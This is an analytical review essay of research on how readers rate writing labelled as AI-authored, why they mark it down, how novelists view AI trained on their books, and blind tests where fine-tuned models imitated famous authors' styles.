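In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 people in the United States, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Each participant read a poem or a short piece of prose and rated it. The researchers randomly told each participant that either AI or a person had written it. ChatGPT wrote the texts in all but one of the experiments, so the claim of a human author was usually false.

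The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations and reports a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen reader who believed the author was human gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who was told it was AI. With no penalty, the chance would be 50%.

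The last experiment used five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition, which people had written between 2018 and 2022. Readers rated their appeal at 4.94 on average when they believed a person had written them, 4.58 when they believed AI had, and 4.64 when they believed a person had used AI. The story mattered much more than the label. The most popular story scored about 2.6 points higher than the least popular one, more than six times the penalty for the AI label.

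Both groups rated the same words, so the penalty does not show that AI writes badly. Raj makes this point to Dolan (2026) in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj and colleagues spent much of the programme looking for conditions in which the penalty would shrink or disappear.

| What the researchers changed | Participants | Effect on the penalty |
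|---|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | 4,095 | Larger for enjoyment of first-person poems, but no reliable difference for stories |
| Poem or prose, and positive, neutral or negative emotion | 2,755 | No reliable difference |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 6,249 | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Instructions to judge artistry, or to judge quality and coherence | 3,590 | No reliable difference |
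| An article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities, read before the story | 1,526 | No reliable difference |
| Facts about the author, or a description that made the author seem more human | 1,799 | No reliable difference |
| A name, a gender and human-like language for the AI | 3,961 | Larger in one experiment, but no difference in three others |
| AI as a tool or collaborator of a human writer | 1,521 | Much the same as for AI alone |
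| Award-winning human stories instead of ChatGPT's | 1,572 | Still present |

The other 423 people took part in an experiment on whether the label gives readers mixed feelings about a story. The label lowered their ratings but didn't give them mixed feelings.

The articles about AI's abilities were meant to test whether being impressed by AI keeps readers from liking a text less when they know AI wrote it. It apparently does not. The articles changed what readers thought AI could do, but readers still gave lower ratings to stories with an AI label.

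Raj and colleagues do not describe telling readers in any of their 16 experiments that a language model predicts words, matches patterns or learns from existing text. The closest they came was giving some readers "objective information" about the author, which described the AI in "descriptive terms". They don't list the facts in their account of the procedure. The penalty was about the same with this information as without it (p = 0.653 for the difference).

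However, that experiment was too small to settle the question. It had about 225 people in each of its eight groups. In a later experiment with groups of a similar size, the difference between two penalties had a standard error of 0.176 points. The average penalty is only about 0.33 points, so even if the facts had removed it completely, an experiment this size would have failed to detect the change about half the time.

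The programme therefore does not show whether the pattern-matching account makes the penalty larger or smaller. To find out, researchers would have to explain next-word prediction to some readers, chosen at random, and then have all the readers judge a text labelled as AI-written. Chen and colleagues gave participants the explanation but did not ask them to judge a story or article.

### Authenticity, effort and threat

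Raj and colleagues also asked readers what they thought of the text and its author. They then used mediation analysis, as Tully and colleagues did with belief in magic, to see which answers could account for the penalty. Perceived authenticity accounted for it most consistently. In the experiment with the award-winning stories, the AI label lowered appeal by 0.393 points and authenticity by 0.473 points. Each point of authenticity was associated with 0.681 points of appeal, so authenticity could account for 0.322 points of the penalty. The remaining 0.071 points could easily be due to chance.

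Authenticity accounts for about 82% of the penalty in this experiment. Across the eight experiments that measured it, the figure is 89% (0.292 of 0.327 points).

Authenticity is a less complete explanation than these figures suggest. Readers rated authenticity and appeal in the same sitting, so some may have called a story authentic because they enjoyed it. People may also use "authentic" to mean "written by a person", in which case a low score mostly restates the label. Several other ratings could also explain the penalty, including how capable the author seemed and how well they seemed to understand human feelings.

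Two of the experiments, with about 1,800 people, measured whether readers felt their identity was under threat. This feeling did not explain the penalty. But people paid about a dollar to read a short story have little at stake, so the result may not apply to those who write stories for a living.

Perceived effort is another possible explanation. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) had 254 Americans read one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude. Some readers saw a human named as the author, some saw Claude named, and some saw no author. They then guessed how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes when a human was named, 6 minutes when Claude was named, and 75 minutes when no author was named.

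People who guessed that the story took longer to write also enjoyed it more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it (r = 0.37). But the AI label made no reliable difference to average ratings, even though it cut the guessed writing time by a factor of more than 20. That is surprising if perceived effort strongly affects enjoyment. Readers may instead have assumed that a story they liked took longer to write.

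Raj and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 2,753 people. For third-person stories, the AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.23 points and creativity by 0.20 points. But among readers who perceived equal effort, the stories with the AI label scored 0.36 points higher for creativity. A likely reason is that few people think software makes an effort, so the readers who credited AI with a lot of it were probably those who most admired the story.

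### The reasons readers give

A reader could rate an AI text lower because it seems copied or recombined, because nobody meant it, because it took no effort, or because it might be false. The pattern-matching explanation most directly supports the first reason. It could also support the others, but a reader can believe that nobody meant a poem without knowing how the software produced it.

Short fiction is a poor test of the worry that AI-written text may be false, since readers don't expect fiction to be true. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) covers six kinds of writing, including news reports, letters, diaries and novels. Each of the 261 Japanese participants read four texts and rated each author for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. They were then told what percentage of the text AI had supposedly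 written or edited, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again.

Ratings generally fell, and they fell further the more of the text AI was said to have written. Participants explained any change in their own words, and the researchers sorted 929 of these comments into nine themes. The 532 comments in five of those themes gave reasons for thinking worse of the author.

| Reason | All texts | Factual descriptions | Letters and emails |
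|---|---|---|---|
| The author seemed less credible or expert | 144 | 39 | 7 |
| The style seemed mechanical or unnatural | 132 | 22 | 21 |
| The author had made too little effort | 103 | 11 | 10 |
| This was the wrong occasion for using AI | 82 | 4 | 29 |
| The text lacked sincerity or a human touch | 71 | 7 | 22 |

People worried about credibility when they read an encyclopedia entry or a news report. One reader doubted that the author had checked the information AI supplied. With letters and emails, people cared much more about sincerity. One reader of a letter encouraging a friend in hospital wanted a few words in the writer's "own voice" instead of a long letter from AI.

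None of the nine themes was about copying or recombining other people's work, and Raj and colleagues don't list it among the explanations they measured. The closest measure is Todasco and Cesare's question about how original the story was, and the label did not reliably change the answers. Researchers have therefore measured readers' concerns about sincerity, effort and credibility, but have barely studied the concern that AI copies or recombines other people's work, which follows most directly from the pattern-matching account.

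The absence of a pattern-matching theme in the comments is modest evidence that this explanation isn't readers' main reason for marking texts down. OpenAI's GPT-5 first sorted the comments and two researchers checked the results, so occasional remarks about copying could have been grouped under broader themes. Nakano and colleagues also didn't ask participants how they thought AI writes. One person felt that a text "lacked a soul" after learning that AI was involved, but it's unclear whether they had pattern matching in mind.

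The idea that AI is sometimes out of place also appears in earlier research. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not people already suspected AI.

### Stories readers invent about AI's part

Nakano and colleagues deceived participants about who wrote the texts. GPT-4o had written all of them, apart from small human corrections, and software chose at random which sentences to highlight as AI's work. The highlighted sentences therefore didn't differ systematically from the rest, but participants still found differences and explained them.

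One participant thought the highlighted parts contained more technical terms, and concluded that AI had handled the technical side and the human the emotional side. Another believed that AI's editing had made the sentences shorter. A third said a story would have been shallow without the passages AI had added. People who learned that AI had written none of a text sometimes praised its author as sincere and intelligent.

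These participants interpreted the text using their theories about how a person and a chatbot share the work of writing. The comments about mechanical style may have arisen in the same way. The style hadn't changed since participants first rated the author, although some may have noticed awkward phrases only on a second look.

A byline can also leave readers to guess what AI did. "Written with the help of AI" could mean that AI corrected the spelling or wrote every sentence. Nakano's participants had more information, because they saw a percentage for the AI share and highlighted sentences. They were most forgiving when they thought AI had assisted the author, and 68% of the comments that called its use appropriate were about texts with a stated AI share below half.

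In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers marked down collaborations between a person and AI about as much as texts by AI alone. They were told only that a person had used an AI model, so they may have assumed the model had written most of the text. The Japanese participants also rated the author, whereas the Americans mostly rated the text. Readers might not blame a novelist for using AI if they know it only checked the grammar.

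### Which readers mind most

Nakano and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy were more tolerant of AI in writing. For example, people who thought they were good at recognising AI lost less trust in the author when told that AI had contributed more to a text. But the researchers measured literacy by asking people to rate how well they could recognise AI, use it in everyday life and resist its influence. They did not measure whether people understood how a language model produces text.

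Self-ratings partly measure confidence and enthusiasm, and in the Future of Life Institute's survey they gave the opposite result from a test of knowledge. The people in Nakano's study who rated themselves highly may simply have liked AI. Todasco and Cesare, who measured attitudes toward AI directly, found that each standard deviation of more positive attitude was associated with a 1.17-point increase in willingness to recommend a story credited to Claude, and a 0.39-point increase for one credited to a human author. Readers who disliked AI preferred the human label, while those who liked AI showed no such preference.

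Findings on familiarity with AI are less consistent. In an early working paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found some sign that people familiar with tools like ChatGPT penalised first-person poems less. They found no consistent pattern across the 16 experiments. For argumentative essays and stories written with AI's help, the penalty seems to vary with readers' familiarity with AI writing assistants and their confidence in their own writing.

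In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool that added text to a passage at different speeds, or with the letters appearing backwards or in random order. People who believed that AI can be creative on its own found the tool more trustworthy. Someone who thinks AI only recombines existing text would probably reject that belief, so this result comes close to linking the pattern-matching explanation to lower trust.

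The link is very weak. The belief accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust, while the way the text appeared on the screen accounted for about 3%. Zhou and colleagues found the link while exploring their data and had not predicted it. Each person rated the tool ten times, and they analysed the ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes a link with a personal belief look more certain than it is. Frequent use could also explain the link, because daily and weekly users trusted the tool more and may also be more likely to see AI as creative.

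### What readers do after giving a lower rating

People may keep reading a text even if they rate it lower because they think AI wrote it. The economist Martin Abel gave 654 people part of a short story, labeled as written by either a human or AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent just as long reading it and were as willing to pay, or to do some work, to read the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more than AI writing.

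In one experiment, Raj and colleagues similarly asked 864 people whether they would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. The label made no significant difference to their choices. Its effect on ratings was also weak in that experiment, so the result is less informative than Abel's.

People may sincerely prefer human writing and still want to know how a story ends. Buying a book is a different decision, because the buyer sees the author's name before reading and has thousands of other books to choose from.

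### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The penalty for text labelled as AI-written didn't fade from March 2023 to June 2024, although readers had time to get used to AI and language models improved a great deal. The first experiment in the 2023 working paper, with 1,383 people, found no penalty for fictional or factual stories about subjects such as the moon landing. This appears to be the pilot study that Raj and colleagues later left out of their main analysis because it included non-fiction. They report that including it makes little difference to the overall result.

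Todasco and Cesare's more recent experiment found no reliable penalty, but it was much smaller. Readers rated the stories 4.72 out of 7 when told the author was human, 4.52 when told it was Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of naming Claude rather than a human is about -0.64 to +0.24 points. That range includes both zero and the average penalty of 0.33 points in the earlier experiments. An experiment of this size would detect a penalty that large only about a third of the time.

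They also excluded 43 of their 300 participants for failing to remember who had supposedly written the story. These readers had seen the author line just before a text of about 200 words, so some people may pay little attention to such labels.

The two sets of experiments also used different stories, labels and questions. To measure a trend, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment every year or so with the same texts. The University of Michigan's account of the 16 experiments calls the future of the penalty an open question, and the small experiment with Claude's stories doesn't answer it.

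### When nobody mentions AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from a friend, colleague or stranger and to judge the sender. They told one group that the sender had written the email alone, a second that AI had generated it, and a third that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about AI, just as most messages arrive without a note about how they were written.

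Zhu and Molnar used a simple formula for how someone who is unsure should judge a sender:

impression when unsure = (chance that the sender wrote it × impression of a sender who wrote it) + (chance that AI wrote it × impression of a sender who used AI)

Suppose a reader would rate the sender 6 for writing an apology themselves and 4 for having AI generate it. If the reader thinks there is a 25% chance that AI wrote it, the rating should be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5. A lower rating would mean that the reader suspects AI more strongly.

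Participants thought much worse of senders they knew had used AI. But those who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if the sender had written every word, even though 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even when Zhu and Molnar raised the possibility of AI use, participants' impressions were more favourable than the researchers thought reasonable.

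That 46% is the share of people who had used AI for at least one message, so the share of messages that AI writes could be much smaller. Some trust in an unlabelled email is therefore sensible. But a reader who doesn't consider AI will trust a message equally whether AI wrote a tenth of the emails they receive or most of them. When readers don't consider AI, a writer who discloses using it can also expect to lose more goodwill than one who doesn't.

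How much readers suspect AI writing depends on where they encounter it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines reviews on Amazon, where readers sometimes suspect that AI wrote a book even when the page doesn't say so. It cites earlier evidence that people distrust AI writing mainly when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and AI texts. A shopper choosing between unfamiliar authors has a reason to wonder which ones are human, but someone reading a friend's thank-you note usually doesn't.

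## How professional writers explain AI writing and how threatened they feel

Novelists have more at stake than people who read short stories for an experiment, because they could lose income to AI, and perhaps some confidence in a skill that took years to learn. Developers also trained language models on huge collections of books, including many novelists' work, without their consent. Writers therefore tend to explain AI writing by talking about its training data. They broadly agree that it learned from books like theirs, but they disagree about what this means for them.

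| | AI is no rival | AI is a rival and a wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where its ability comes from | Patterns in books that people wrote | Patterns in books that people wrote |
| What it can do | Only recombine existing work | Write like the authors it learned from |
| What readers want | New ideas, or a particular person's voice | A good book, and many will accept an imitation |
| Conclusion | Writers have little to fear | Writers must compete with a product made from their own unpaid work |

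This disagreement depends on how good the imitations are and what readers will buy, so learning more about next-word prediction wouldn't settle it. A writer can also accept parts of both arguments, for example by expecting AI novels to be derivative but still sell well.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of fiction that people generated with chatbots, attributes AI's ability to the writing it took. The study says ChatGPT can do a passable impression of the American novelist Ben Lerner because OpenAI undoubtedly trained it on his books, and that such models could hurt writers' livelihoods while "feeding off their labor". OpenAI probably did train ChatGPT on Lerner's books, but the impression alone doesn't prove it, because a model can also learn something about a novelist's style from reviews and long quotations.

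### What writers say about their books as training data

For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 33 writers in North America, including novelists, poets, journalists and fan fiction writers. Many doubted that language models could be creative. One called their output "regurgitation". Another said that asking a model to rewrite a scene in Cormac McCarthy's voice felt like a "cheat code", because McCarthy had spent his whole life developing that voice. Both comparisons describe a machine that reuses other people's work, but only "cheat code" implies that the output is useful.

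Few of these writers objected to people drawing on each other's work. "We're all building off of each other constantly," said one novelist, who was happy for their books to be used in other people's work. Several thought a person changes a borrowed idea in a way that a model can't. A romance novelist said that a favourite book had shaped her best one, but "it's still coming through me". She expected ChatGPT to mimic her poorly.

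She was also one of the most worried people in the study. She had asked her financial adviser how soon she could retire, because she expected it to become harder to earn a living once "so many people can do exactly what I do". Another professional romance novelist thought writers like them had "very little to worry about", since readers wanted their particular style, but still feared that AI would put other artists out of work. A third novelist couldn't see why anybody would buy an AI imitation of their books while the real ones were on sale, and was rather pleased to have "had an influence on the way this machine thinks".

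These three writers all saw AI as an imitator that had learned from existing books. They differed in how loyal they expected their readers to be. Money also mattered, and a poet who had made $20 from poetry in a lifetime felt ambivalent about the effect of language models on poets' careers.

Most of the 33 writers thought that language models didn't yet write well enough to compete with them directly. The study appeared in September 2024, so some may have changed their minds since.

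The size of the training data also made it hard for writers to say what anyone owed them. One novelist felt like "a little drop of water in a huge ocean". Gero and colleagues put GPT-3's training data at about 700 gigabytes. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 0.6 megabytes, or a little under a millionth of that. Their own estimate of the share is several hundred times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A journalist, considering what payment might amount to, said, "I don't actually want a check for 23 cents."

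More writers seem to feel wronged by AI than threatened by it. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 writers, visual artists and programmers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, and describe training without consent, credit or payment as a common complaint among creative workers. In *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, all participants agreed that developers should not train models on copyrighted creative work without consent and compensation. Most would have refused consent even if offered money.

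The Skeptic's *Generative AI is only a threat to writers if they’re not paid*, an essay by a writer who also works as an AI trainer, makes payment the deciding issue in its title. Payment could make up for using books without permission, but it would do less about competition, because a model trained on licensed novels could still write cheap ones.

### What British novelists expect

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published novelists and 74 literary agents, editors and other people in publishing, carried out between February and May 2025.

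| What the novelists said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely | 51% |
| They know that developers trained AI on their work without permission or payment | 59% |
| AI has already reduced their income | 39% |
| They expect AI to reduce their future income | 85% |

At least 34% of the novelists expect to lose income but don't think AI is likely to replace them entirely (85% minus 51%). At least 20% know that developers used their work but don't report losing income so far. The novelists chose to take part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to.

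Part of the lost income comes from the other work that most authors need to get by. Collett says that freelance copywriting and translation are "rapidly drying up". Even if novelists are right that AI will never write a good novel, losing this work can leave them unable to afford to write their next one. Some authors also reported competition from AI-generated books, including some on sale under the authors' own names.

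The University of Cambridge account describes a widespread belief in the industry that AI will make fiction blander and more formulaic, because models "regurgitate" centuries of earlier text. In the same account, Collett points to the "brutal irony" that the tools affecting novelists probably learned from millions of pirated novels. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that respondents thought romance, thrillers and crime were most at risk and literary fiction least. Two-thirds of all those surveyed considered romance writers "extremely threatened".

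This ranking fits the view that AI recombines familiar patterns, since romance and crime novels have more conventions to recombine. But respondents may also have been thinking of the many self-published genre books. The survey shows how many novelists feel their livelihood is under threat, but not whether that feeling is related to how they explain AI, because the reported results don't compare novelists with different explanations.

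Tracy Chevalier, who wrote *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, told the survey that if AI novels are cheaper to produce, she expects publishers to choose them and readers to buy them, as people buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones. Because her argument is about price, it would apply just as well to a machine that had real ideas. Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry image of the web is instead about what the machine does to text.

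### A blind test of imitations

In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), professional writers tried an early writing assistant and often complained that it lacked taste and intention. The paper attributed this to developers training language models on both good and bad writing and rewarding them equally for reconstructing either. It suggested that fine-tuning on literary text might help.

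Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers compete with AI at imitating 50 famous authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Nearly all the writers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing.

1. For each author, three of the writers received 20 sample extracts, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a passage by that author which they hadn't been shown.
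2. Each wrote a version of that passage, of up to 450 words, in the author's style. They earned $75 apiece and had no time limit.
3. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.
4. For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the author's complete works as e-books and cut them into short extracts. GPT-4o summarised each extract, and they then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passage used in the test.
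5. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI versions without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one and, with the original passage beside them, the one closer to the author's style. No writer judged their own work.

The results below are odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours AI. The percentages are the approximate share of choices that went to AI.

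| Readers and question | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

These odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages they come from. Each is the odds of choosing the AI version divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If 74% of choices go to AI, the odds are 0.74 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 2.85 for AI and 0.26 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.35 for the human, so the odds ratio is 2.85 ÷ 0.35, or about 8. The share of choices that went to AI equals the square root of the odds ratio divided by one plus that square root.

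With prompting alone, trained readers strongly preferred the human versions, while general readers slightly preferred the AI versions for quality and had no clear preference on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI versions for both quality and style. Trained readers preferred them modestly for quality (95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%) and much more clearly for style.

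Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for the same amount of writing at the MFA writers' rate. The $81 covers only the raw text, which someone would still have to turn into a novel.

### What the test does to each argument

The results weaken the argument that AI is no rival to writers because it can only recombine patterns. The fine-tuned models learned an author's habits from their complete works and applied them to a new summary. That is a fair example of recombining, and the results don't show that the models did anything more. But readers liked the output, so even if AI only recombines, that isn't enough to show that nobody will want its writing.

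The test doesn't undermine one such reason, a novelist's belief that AI can't come up with a story worth telling. Everyone worked from a summary of a passage that a famous author had already written, so neither the MFA writers nor the models had to think of what to say or hold a plot together for 300 pages. The MFA writers were also imitating someone else, which is not what they had trained to do best.

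Some descriptions of AI prose turned out to apply to a product's default settings. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". That describes ordinary chatbot prose well, and trained readers disliked such prose partly for its clichés. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer detectably affected their choices. An AI detector recognised 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of those produced after fine-tuning.

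The argument that AI writes well because it took writers' work has more support. Models improved a lot after extra training on an author's books, and it is hard to see where a model would get Han Kang's style if not from her writing. But the gain in quality may not have depended on using that author's books, because any well-edited fiction might have rid GPT-4o of its chatbot manner. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on another author's books or on out-of-copyright novels, and compare it with the model trained on the author's own. The amount an author had published made almost no difference to the results, so a writer with a few books may be as easy to imitate as one with a long career.

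Chakrabarty and colleagues summarize their own explanation as "humans read; AI systems copy", meaning that developers must copy books to train a model. The phrase could mislead people about the output, which was not copied. Although models can reproduce some famous novels almost word for word, these outputs shared little wording with the originals, scoring between 0.16 and 0.23 on a measure where identical texts score 1.

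The fine-tuning results come from only 30 AI passages, one for each author, though each was compared with three human versions and many people judged every pair. The readers also didn't know that AI had written any of the passages. People usually rate a text lower when they are told that AI wrote it, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say their study can't show whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if those were labeled as AI-written.

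### Why blind tests disagree

Other blind tests have pointed both ways. Ordinary readers have preferred AI poems to Shakespeare's, while critics ranked stories by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from who was judging. They reanalysed five sets of data, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers:

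1. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how its themes connect and how its emotional tone changes.
2. For each reader, they took pairs of stories and trained a program to predict from the differences in these features which one the reader had preferred.
3. They recorded which features the program relied on most, as a rough picture of that reader's taste.
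4. They grouped readers with similar pictures.

Readers fell into two groups. In one, mostly ordinary readers, preferences depended more on readability and richness of language. In the other, mostly experts, they depended more on the development of themes, variety of style and the emotional course of the story. Ordinary readers can therefore prefer a fluent but conventional AI story to one that critics prefer, without either group being mistaken.

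This fits the reasons people gave in the imitation test. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) covers the same 28 writers and a smaller group of general readers. The general readers often chose a passage because it flowed or was "easier to follow". One complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The writers commented more on narrative voice, imagery and what a sentence revealed about a character.

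One weakness of this explanation is that each of the five datasets used mainly one kind of reader. Experts and ordinary readers therefore mostly judged different stories, which may account for some of the difference between the groups. The imitation test avoids this problem because both groups read the same passages. It also shows that ordinary readers don't share one taste. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among general readers about quality was 0.08 with prompting alone, compared with 0.41 among trained readers.

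Blind tests tend to cover old models because publishing takes time. *How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), for example, used ChatGPT-4. The study gave 58 people with a background in creative writing the openings of 25 Japanese stories, each with four endings to rank: the author's own, one written by AI without special instructions, one written by AI with detailed instructions, and one drafted by AI and edited by the author. The edited endings ranked highest for quality but lowest for originality. Most differences were small, and the only statistically significant one was between the edited endings and those AI wrote without special instructions.

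The team included a fiction writer, and its paper attributes ChatGPT's fluent text to "statistical pattern-matching rather than intentional expression". The paper argues that ChatGPT therefore does best with styles that are common in its training data. Literary fiction depends on uncommon ones. This is a more careful version of the argument that AI is no rival, because it includes a prediction of where AI should struggle. The fine-tuning results suggest that developers can get around this problem by making an uncommon style common in the last stage of training.

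Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred the AI passages to the human ones. The participants were not a representative sample of book buyers, but the result is close to the 57% for general readers in the prompted condition. The imitation test used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times, so writers who take comfort from what trained readers thought of prompted AI are relying on a comparison with older software.

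### What people value after reading about AI

AI can threaten people's sense of being special as well as their income. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published research in 2023 on how people respond to that threat. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) recounts that they became interested when AI was beating the best players of the board game Go. Santoro noticed that people "often seemed defensive" and turned the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. Monin kept hearing that AI was "just mimicry and pattern matching" from people who seemed to forget that humans also learn by imitation.

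Psychologists have long argued that people define themselves partly by contrast with groups they don't belong to. Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become such a group. They listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others.

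They then gave about 800 people an article to read. Half read about the "artificial intelligence revolution" and half about the remarkable qualities of trees. Afterwards, everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, just mentioning that AI was improving had the same effect.

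Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect, but they found no sign of an older effect of the same name, in which people drop a criterion once a machine meets it. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that participants did not rate logic, language or memory as any less essential, but gave more weight to other criteria.

The experiments, with about 5,000 participants, show that news about AI changes what people say is essential to being human. They are less direct evidence that people feel threatened, since being reminded of the contrast between people and machines could lead to the same answers. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and participants weren't judging work in their own profession. Xu et al. (2025) start from the related idea that people who see robots as capable of acting for themselves may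 play down how much this ability matters to being human. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 people, on pictures and music rather than writing. It argues that AI art threatens the belief that only humans are creative. Participants thought the same work was less creative, and felt less awe, when they believed AI had made it.

The MFA writers' reactions resembled what Santoro and Monin found. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them a few weeks after the imitation test. They first sent each writer ten pairs of passages in which a judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred the AI's to someone else's. Several responded by saying that the value of writing lay outside the finished text. One described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which AI would take away from anyone who used it. Another expected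 readers to want more fiction based on the author's own life, because ChatGPT has no life to draw on.

Blind tests can't refute this view because it isn't about how good the text is. The view may help writers keep their sense of what makes their work worthwhile, but it will protect their income only if readers value the same things and can tell which books have them.

### Whether "only pattern matching" works as a defence

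Some of the MFA writers instead explained the AI's writing by how the model works. Asked about having praised AI passages, a poet said one way to "rationalize this as a writer" was to think of AI as something that thrives on mass data. It made sense to the poet that a model given enough of an author's work could pick up the patterns of grammar and structure that the poet had praised. Another writer compared doing a paid task in limited time to a model that was "literally just detecting patterns and spitting out output".

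Chakrabarty and Dhillon interpret such remarks as a way for writers to explain an upsetting result. If AI won because of the quantity of its data, writers don't have to conclude that it was better at the craft. The poet's word "rationalize" supports this interpretation, and it is the closest evidence there is that writers use the pattern-matching explanation to defend themselves against feeling threatened.

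The evidence is still thin. The interviewers asked the writers to make sense of what had happened, so they were bound to get explanations of some kind. They did not measure how threatened anyone felt before and after giving one. The poet's explanation may also be correct, and finding it comforting would be no reason to think it false.

A similar explanation no longer reassured another writer, a fiction student. She had often heard that AI was "just operating off of cliche" and things people had already written. But the passages read to her like the work of "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony", and she concluded that AI was "a lot more threatening" than people expected. She had taken the explanation to mean that AI couldn't write well, so she saw good writing as evidence against the explanation. Good writing would be expected under the poet's interpretation,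 which was that AI could imitate anyone with enough published work.

The pattern-matching explanation also comforts people only if they believe they write differently from AI, and some of the MFA writers weren't sure they did. One saw no difference between the way AI makes prose more uniform and the way American writing programmes do. Another said that writers already think "algorithmically" about their books, because "the market is inside our brains already".

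No study appears to have tested whether "it is only pattern matching" works as a defence. Santoro and Monin designed their experiments partly because they had heard this phrase, but they measured which attributes people thought essential, not whether people agreed with the phrase. Chen and colleagues did not ask whether people felt threatened, and Tully and colleagues asked about fear for humanity but not about people's own jobs or talent.

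Testing whether writers use the pattern-matching explanation to defend themselves against feeling threatened, and whether it works, would take two experiments. In the first, researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of a group of writers that readers had preferred AI's work to theirs, then ask the whole group how far they agreed that AI only recombines existing text. If the explanation is a defence, the writers who were told this should agree more. In the second, researchers would tell all the writers that readers had preferred AI's work, but give only half of them the pattern-matching explanation to read. They would then compare how threatened the two halves felt about their income and, separately, about their talent, because the explanation might reassure writers about their talent without easing their worries about money.
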